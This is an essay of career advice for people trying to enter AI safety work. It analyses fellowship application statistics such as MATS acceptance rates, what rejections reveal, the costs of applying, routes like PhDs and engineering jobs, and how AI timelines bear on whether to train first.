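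Nobody seems to have measured how long juniors wait for a first job, so the evidence comes from personal accounts. *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers* describes finishing a highly selective pre-university fellowship, expecting to reach the next stage fairly easily, and then spending six months trying.

The most detailed account is *From comfort zone to frontiers of impact* (2025), by Jim, an urban planning consultant who set out at 57 to work on existential risk. By the end of 2024 the search had taken about 740 hours, including courses, conferences and conversations with some 140 people. Jim made about 50 applications and received about 50 rejections before MATS offered a job as operations director in June 2025. Jim had part-time work, savings and a supportive family throughout, and few new graduates could afford a search like that.

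People who leave the field are the hardest to count because they stop answering its surveys. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* cites a survey of around 80 people working on AI safety, animal welfare and similar causes. Of these, 59% reported burnout and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. The respondents chose to take part and were still working on these causes, so the survey can't show how many people leave.

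Better data exist for academic science. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) followed 1,184 junior scientists who applied for a major grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and scored just above or just below the funding cut-off. The two groups looked similar beforehand, so later differences probably came from the funding decision. Narrowly missing a grant raised a scientist's chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system within ten years by about 12.6 percentage points. These were trained researchers competing for grants averaging $1.3 million, so the effect on a 22-year-old who misses a summer fellowship could be quite different.

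### Returning applicants at MATS

People who had applied to MATS before did much better in summer 2026 than first-timers.

| Group | Returning applicants whom mentors ranked | First-timers whom mentors ranked |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 86 of 567 (15.2%) | 102 of 1,633 (6.2%) |
| Empirical-track applicants who reached mentors | 72 of 278 (25.9%) | 75 of 513 (14.6%) |

Returning applicants were 1.6 times as likely to reach mentors on this track, and mentors were then 1.8 times as likely to rank them. The 95% intervals for the two rates in the second row, 21% to 31% and 12% to 18%, don't overlap. These figures don't support MATS's commentary, which attributes most of the gap to the earlier stages and suggests that mentors didn't see the two groups very differently.

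By that stage the two groups had almost the same average application score (2.51 and 2.44), so mentors were responding to something the score did not measure. Returning applicants may have known more about the mentors' research, or had another year of their own research to describe. Some may also have met the mentors.

The returning applicants include a few former MATS fellows, because the form asked only whether people had applied before. If former fellows received a tenth of the 126 offers, roughly the share one reader of Clay's analysis found in past cohorts, removing them would lower the returning applicants' overall offer rate from 15% to about 13%. That is still twice the rate for first-time applicants.

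Returning applicants can have a higher success rate than first-time applicants even if nobody improved during the extra year. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a fellowship for the first time. A fifth of them are stronger applicants with a 20% chance per attempt, and the rest have a 1.25% chance, so the programme accepts 50. A year later, half of the rejected stronger applicants try again, but only a tenth of the others do. Of these 80 stronger and 79 weaker applicants, about 17 get in. Their success rate is 11%, more than double the original 5%, entirely because stronger applicants were more likely to return.

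If every rejected applicant had been equally likely to return, the acceptance rate for returning applicants would have been 4.4%, slightly below the rate for first-timers, because MATS had already taken some of the strongest people. Returning applicants must therefore have improved or been stronger than the average rejected applicant to begin with, and probably both.

Wang and colleagues tried to separate these two explanations among the scientists. Those who narrowly missed a grant and stayed in the NIH system published about as many papers as the narrow winners, but 16.1% of their papers in the next five years were among the most cited 5% in their field, compared with 13.3% for the winners. To test whether this was because the weaker scientists had left, they removed winners with many papers but few highly cited ones until both groups had lost the same share of people. The near-miss group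 still did better, which is fairly good evidence that some of those who stayed improved.

MATS could run a simpler test by matching each returning applicant to their earlier application. If returning applicants' old scores were already well above those of people who never returned, much of the gap is self-selection. If their old scores were ordinary and their new ones are high, these applicants are improving. Recent changes to the form would make the scores harder to compare, but mentors' rankings from both years would help.

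### What a rejection tells an applicant

Applicants learn little from a single rejection by a very selective programme, because nearly everyone gets one. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* puts many fellowships' acceptance rates below 3%. The table uses the invented applicants from the last example, a fifth of whom have a 20% chance of acceptance per attempt.

| Rejections so far | Chance of being in the stronger group | Chance that the next application succeeds |
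|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 17% | 4.4% |
| 2 | 14% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 10% | 3.1% |
| 8 | 4% | 2.1% |

Four rejections halve the chance that someone is in the stronger group. But a person in that group still has a 41% chance of being rejected four times in a row, so four rejections don't prove that someone is outside it.

The stage at which someone is rejected is much more informative. Suppose 80% of the stronger applicants and 25% of the others reach mentors, which would put 36% of the pool at that stage, about the same as at MATS. Someone rejected before that stage has only a 6% chance of being in the stronger group. Someone rejected after mentors consider them has a 39% chance, almost double what it was before they applied.

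Real applicants don't fall neatly into two groups, and repeated rejections aren't independent. An applicant rejected five times because of the same vague project description has learned only one thing. Programmes also look for different qualities. The applicant mentioned earlier who spent 22 hours on an unsuccessful MATS application received offers from two other full-time fellowships, Astra and ERA, in the same season.

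Outside advice can provide some of the feedback that a form letter leaves out. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, suggests that applicants talk to people at the organisations where they hope to work and ask what next step would best position them for a job there in three months. The answer might be to publish a project they already have, which would take less time than another year of training.

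### The cost of applying

At 22 hours per application, an applicant with a 20% chance of success spends an average of 110 hours per offer, while one with a 1.25% chance spends 1,760 hours, or 44 weeks of full-time work. These figures are upper limits because an applicant rejected at the first stage never does the coding test or the work test. Still, four full applications would take 88 hours, almost enough for three of BlueDot's 30-hour research projects.

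Each application takes less time when people apply to several programmes at once. Astra, for example, accepted the coding score and references already submitted to MATS. The same applicant spent about 61 hours applying to seven programmes and got three offers, one of them from the part-time fellowship SPAR. Sending the same CV to one programme every two months takes more time and teaches the applicant less. It therefore makes sense to apply to five or six programmes in one season, then stop and do something that would change the next application.

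*Stop applying and get to work* describes about seven months of applying for jobs and fellowships in 2025, after which its writer gave up and began offering specific help for free to people whose work seemed important. It argues that applicants spend their time learning to look competent when they could be learning to do the work, and that this is a particularly bad use of time for anyone who expects powerful AI soon.

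The advice is meant for people who can motivate themselves and have enough money to live on. Its writer had support from the EA Hotel, which gives people working on such projects free or cheap food and accommodation. Free work can also take up a senior person's time, because they have to explain the task and check the result. An offer to fix a specific bug, with the fix attached, is much easier to accept than an offer to help with anything.

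Jim's experience gives the idea some support. Jim spent six months as the part-time, unpaid chief operating officer of Cadenza Labs, a small research group, which added recent experience to Jim's CV. Three of the four references for the MATS job came from activities during the search. Jim's main skills had hardly changed in that time, but people in the field had now seen them.

### Getting experience elsewhere first

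Most people at advanced fellowships don't seem to have done an earlier one. Few of the alumni in Clay's data had, which Clay takes as a sign that programmes mostly recruit from outside the usual fellowship route. Even allowing for gaps in the alumni's profiles, it is clearly normal to get in with experience from elsewhere.

The table compares five ways to get it. The entries describe typical cases, and a good or bad manager can easily matter more than the route.

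| Route | Time | Pay | Supervision | What an employer can see afterwards | Risk of drifting away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning engineering | 1–3 years | Usually the highest | Regular, but on the company's priorities | Job record and a manager's reference, often no public code | High, because a move may mean a pay cut |
| PhD | 3–7 years | A stipend | Perhaps one meeting a week | Papers and a supervisor's reference | Low if the thesis is on safety, otherwise moderate |
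| Research assistance | 1–2 years | Modest salary | Close, if the lead researcher has time | A share in a paper and a detailed reference | Low to moderate |
| Independent work | A few months at a time | Savings or a grant | Little unless the person arranges it | Whatever the person publishes | Moderate, mostly through isolation or lack of money |
| Government | 1–3 years | Steady salary | Regular | Policy knowledge and contacts, though much of the work may be confidential | Moderate |

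Engineering is the safest choice financially and gives people the experience that many technical adverts ask for. But an engineer can spend two years writing code to other people's specifications, which AI agents increasingly do. A job that involves choosing experiments or judging results would be better preparation, even at a less famous company. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports that the leaders who answered 80,000 Hours' 2025 survey also recommended start-ups for engineering and operations, partly because people there learn to move fast.

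People disagree about the value of a PhD. In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, Adam Gleave, who runs the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that a PhD is a strong way to learn to develop and evaluate research ideas. Research leads need those skills and are scarce. Gleave thinks independent research and engineering-focused jobs are usually much worse training for that role, and that many early-career people undervalue PhDs.

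*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* argues that a PhD takes three to seven years, that the supervisor may not know the student's specific area, and that companies and nonprofits usually offer more frequent check-ins. It adds that people in machine learning and AI safety care about good work, not degrees. But it accepts that a PhD can be a good time to build a body of such work, and that the mentor's quality matters most. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. There is a good case for a PhD if someone wants to lead research and has found an excellent supervisor, but a person who wants to run experiments on someone else's agenda probably doesn't need one.

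*You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* makes a more modest case to people who have just finished a programme such as MATS without a clear next step. It argues that a PhD is often better than independent research and is a good place to develop a plan. The drawback is that almost a year can pass between applying and starting. Applying takes some evenings and a little help from referees, and an applicant who gets a job in the meantime can turn the place down.

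Research assistance is probably the most underrated route. An assistant works closely with someone who chooses research questions, and an employer can later ask that person how the assistant responded when an experiment failed. But these posts, like junior jobs in AI safety, take time from senior researchers, who have little to spare. A university group working on a neighbouring subject, such as the reliability of machine-learning systems, may have more room for assistants.

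Independent work is the easiest option to start and to stop, so it suits a gap of three months but not a period of two years. The survey respondents strongly advised people to publish their work, because employers need evidence that an applicant is capable and reasonable. Barnes mentions blog posts, videos and small tools as well as research. Someone working alone should also find a person who will criticise the work every week or two, since nobody else will notice if the project isn't making progress.

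General policy work can also lead into AI policy. Todd describes the career of Jess Whittlestone, who studied philosophy at Oxford, worked on evidence-based policy at the Behavioural Insights Team, and then moved into AI ethics and policy. Whittlestone later led the AI policy team at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank.

Nobody has measured how many people take one of these routes intending to return to AI safety and never do. Returning gets harder each year as their salary rises, they win promotions, and they lose touch with the people who would have written them a reference. Someone who goes into industry can reduce the risk by choosing a date to apply again, living on roughly what a fellowship would pay, and finishing one small safety project a year.

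### Training first when powerful AI may come soon

Training is worth less if AI transforms the world before the person can use it. People who accept this still disagree about what someone early in their career should do.

In a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Todd described three scenarios: AI takes over AI research within a couple of years, it does so in the early 2030s, or progress stalls for decades. The fastest scenario may be the most dangerous, so established people have a reason to concentrate on it. But a new student can do little in two years, whereas someone who has spent ten years working their way up in government might have 10 or 100 times as much influence. Todd therefore thinks younger people should generally plan for the middle scenario.

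In *Broad timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that nobody should plan around a single date for the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. Ord gives it a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so a project that needs five years to produce results keeps about 80% of its value. Ord guesses that if someone's best option, such as a PhD, takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best option about half the time once they allow for AI's arrival.

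A commenter on the same essay disagrees and thinks most people should focus on the near future. The commenter puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research at 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. They argue that work aimed at an early arrival does more good, because fewer people are doing it and the danger is greater. They add that such work usually remains useful if AI arrives late, while work aimed at a late arrival is less often useful if AI arrives early.

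A simple model shows how much the value of training first depends on these estimates. Suppose someone could start useful work today or train for two years first, and nothing they do counts after transformative AI arrives. If it arrives in five years, training leaves them three, so they would need to get 67% more done in each of those years to match what they could have done without training. If it arrives in 15 years, they would need to get only 15% more done per year. The table averages over three possible arrival dates.

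| Chance that AI arrives in 2, 5 or 15 years | Extra yearly output needed to justify training | If work counts three times as much when AI arrives in 2 or 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, 15%, 80% | 18% | 24% |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | 28% | 46% |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 57% | 98% |

The first row is close to Ord's estimate for the next five years and the second is close to the commenter's, although the two are forecasting different events. In the second row, the average time left is 9.25 years without training and 7.25 years after it, so training has to raise output by 28% (9.25 / 7.25 = 1.28). Ord, Todd and the commenter gave their views in the spring of 2026, and a lower row suits a reader who now expects powerful AI sooner.

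Two years of good training could plausibly make a beginner 28% more productive for years afterwards. But the fair comparison is with the same person after two years in a job, where they would also have learned a lot. That makes the 98% in the last column very hard to reach, and even 46% is far from certain.

The model also assumes that the person can start useful work today, and most juniors can't, because nobody has offered them a post. If a junior would otherwise spend the first year on unsuccessful applications, the 28% in the second row falls to 14%. It falls by the same amount if the training is itself half as useful as a job, as it might be for a PhD student whose thesis is on safety. Training is therefore usually the better choice for a junior without an offer, even on fairly short forecasts. A junior offered a well-supervised job should usually take it, since it provides most of the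 training too.

A full PhD is harder to justify. Under the second row's forecast, a five-year one has to raise later output by 43% if the thesis research is half as useful as a job, and by 85% if the research has nothing to do with safety. The choice of topic can therefore matter more than the decision to do a PhD.

### A final-year undergraduate

In the December before graduation, a hypothetical computer science student has taken a BlueDot course and finished one part-time project. The student wants to do experimental AI safety research and has no savings.

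Applying to five full-time fellowships might take about 45 hours if the answers are reusable. With the mixture of stronger and weaker applicants used above, the chance of at least one offer is about 18%. That makes applying worth the time, but the student still needs a paid job lined up for the summer in case no offer comes. They should therefore apply for engineering and research assistant posts during the same months, and to a few PhD programmes if they would like to lead research and there is a suitable supervisor.

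If a fellowship makes an offer, the student should take it and ask whether the other employer will allow a later start. If all five programmes reject the student, it is worth comparing the letters to see how far each application got. Under the assumptions above, a student who reached mentors at three of the five is about as likely to be a strong applicant as before, and could reasonably apply again next season while working. A student who never got past the first stage should probably work for a full year before trying again.

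The student needs a plan for that year. They might ask to work on testing models and spend three hours a week reproducing a published safety result. By the following December, they would have about six months of paid engineering experience, a manager who can give a reference, and public work that shows how they handle an experiment. They could then apply to another five programmes with a noticeably different application.

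### A second-year PhD student

The second student is working on image recognition and has three years left. They have one published paper and a steady stipend, but they increasingly doubt that their thesis matters. They are thinking of leaving to work on AI safety.

A student who leaves a PhD without an offer loses an income and a supervisor, and gains only more time for applications. Returning to a PhD is also much harder than leaving one. A better first step is to apply for a summer fellowship while staying enrolled, and to ask the supervisor whether a thesis chapter could cover a relevant topic, such as why image models fail on unfamiliar inputs. If the supervisor agrees, the student can do safety research and get a reference without having to move.

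Suppose a safety team then offers the student a permanent job. On the second row's forecast, if the rest of the thesis is on safety and half as useful as the job, staying for the remaining three years is the better choice only if it makes the student at least 21% more productive afterwards than taking the job now would. If the thesis stays on image recognition, the gain has to be at least 42%. A student who hopes to lead research and is learning a lot from their supervisor might gain 21%. Few would gain 42%, so a student whose thesis will stay on image recognition should probably accept the job, after asking the university for a leave of absence in case it goes badly.

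A three-month fellowship is different because it is temporary. The student should take it during the summer or a leave of absence, and decide about the PhD only when they know whether an extension or a job will follow.

### Signs that a plan is failing

Rejections alone are weak evidence of a problem, for the reasons above. Two seasons of applications that end at the same early stage, with nothing new on the CV in between, are more worrying. In that case, the applicant should skip the next season and use the time to finish a piece of work for the CV, or try a different kind of role.

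Another is that nobody experienced has looked at the person's work for six months. This happens easily to people working alone, PhD students with absent supervisors, and engineers whose managers only check deadlines. Sending a short write-up to three researchers with one precise question might fix it. If nobody replies, the work may be hard to follow or on a question no one else cares about.

For someone gaining experience outside AI safety, letting a planned reapplication date pass twice is a warning sign. They may have found a career they prefer, which is a good outcome if they admit it. If they still want to work on safety, a part-time fellowship such as SPAR would let them test that without quitting their job.

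Money and health limit how long someone can search for a post in AI safety. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* describes a resident of one programme who arrived well connected and fairly sure they would make a major life change to work in the field, but who quickly burned out and moved back towards a more conventional career. Someone who is losing sleep over applications, or has less than three months' living costs left, should take an ordinary paid job first and resume the search when their health and savings can withstand another rejection.
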